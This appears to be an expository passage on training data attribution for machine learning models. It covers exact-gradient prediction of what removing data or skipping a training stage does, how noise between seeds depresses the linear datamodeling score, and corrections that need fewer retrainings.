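A developer investigating an existing model wants to know what effect a stage had in that particular run, while one who plans to train again needs the average effect over many possible runs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that the first case involves no chance once the starting weights and data order are fixed, so perfect prediction is possible in principle. Their exact-gradient method, which Lee and colleagues also used, came close when a random 1% of the data was removed. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter language model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that computing one gradient takes about as much compute as training, and that this gradient can be used to predict the effect of any removal on a given test question.

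Such results may not carry over to another run. When Lee and colleagues changed the batch size, optimiser or damping (a constant that smooths the optimiser's updates), the rankings of the same blocks correlated at no more than 0.09. Broader patterns were more stable. Worked examples were consistently among the most influential data across runs, and deleting all of them reduced the number of test problems solved, out of 200, from 148 to 0.

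Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, study how to check predictions of average effects. The standard test, the linear datamodeling score, works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, here half of it each time.
2. Retrain on each subset with several random seeds, and average the model's output on a test question.
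3. Use the attribution method to predict those outputs, and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual values.
4. Average the correlations over many test questions.

Random differences between training runs lower the score even if the predictions are perfect. If $\lambda$ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, and $R$ is the number of runs per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks to

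$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The next table applies this formula to their three measured values of $\lambda$.

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | Perfect method, 1 run per subset | Perfect method, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, questions and answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Chance affects the image classifier far more than the two language models, perhaps because the classifier started from random weights while the language models were already pretrained. With only one run per subset, even a perfect method would appear mediocre.

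More runs per subset reduce the problem, but Vary and colleagues found a method that needs fewer runs. They estimate the variance between seeds from as few as two runs per subset and subtract its contribution. This reproduced the usual five-seed score just as accurately with two to five times fewer retrainings. Using few subsets also biases the rank correlation. After they corrected for this bias, 32 subsets gave as accurate a result for the image classifier as 96 had without the correction.

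They tried these corrections on four attribution methods. TracIn and SOURCE combine gradients from several checkpoints in a training run, EK-FAC approximates the effect of reweighting examples from the final checkpoint, and TRAK compares compressed gradients from trained models. On GPT-2, EK-FAC scored only 0.464 with five seeds, even after averaging over ten models. Removing the remaining noise would raise that only to about 0.48, so most of the shortfall comes from the method.

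A good score on this test would not validate an estimate of a stage effect, because the test removes random subsets of data from throughout training, whereas skipping a stage removes one consecutive block of updates. To validate the estimate, researchers would have to skip whole stages under several seeds and compare the estimated and measured effects in size as well as ranking.
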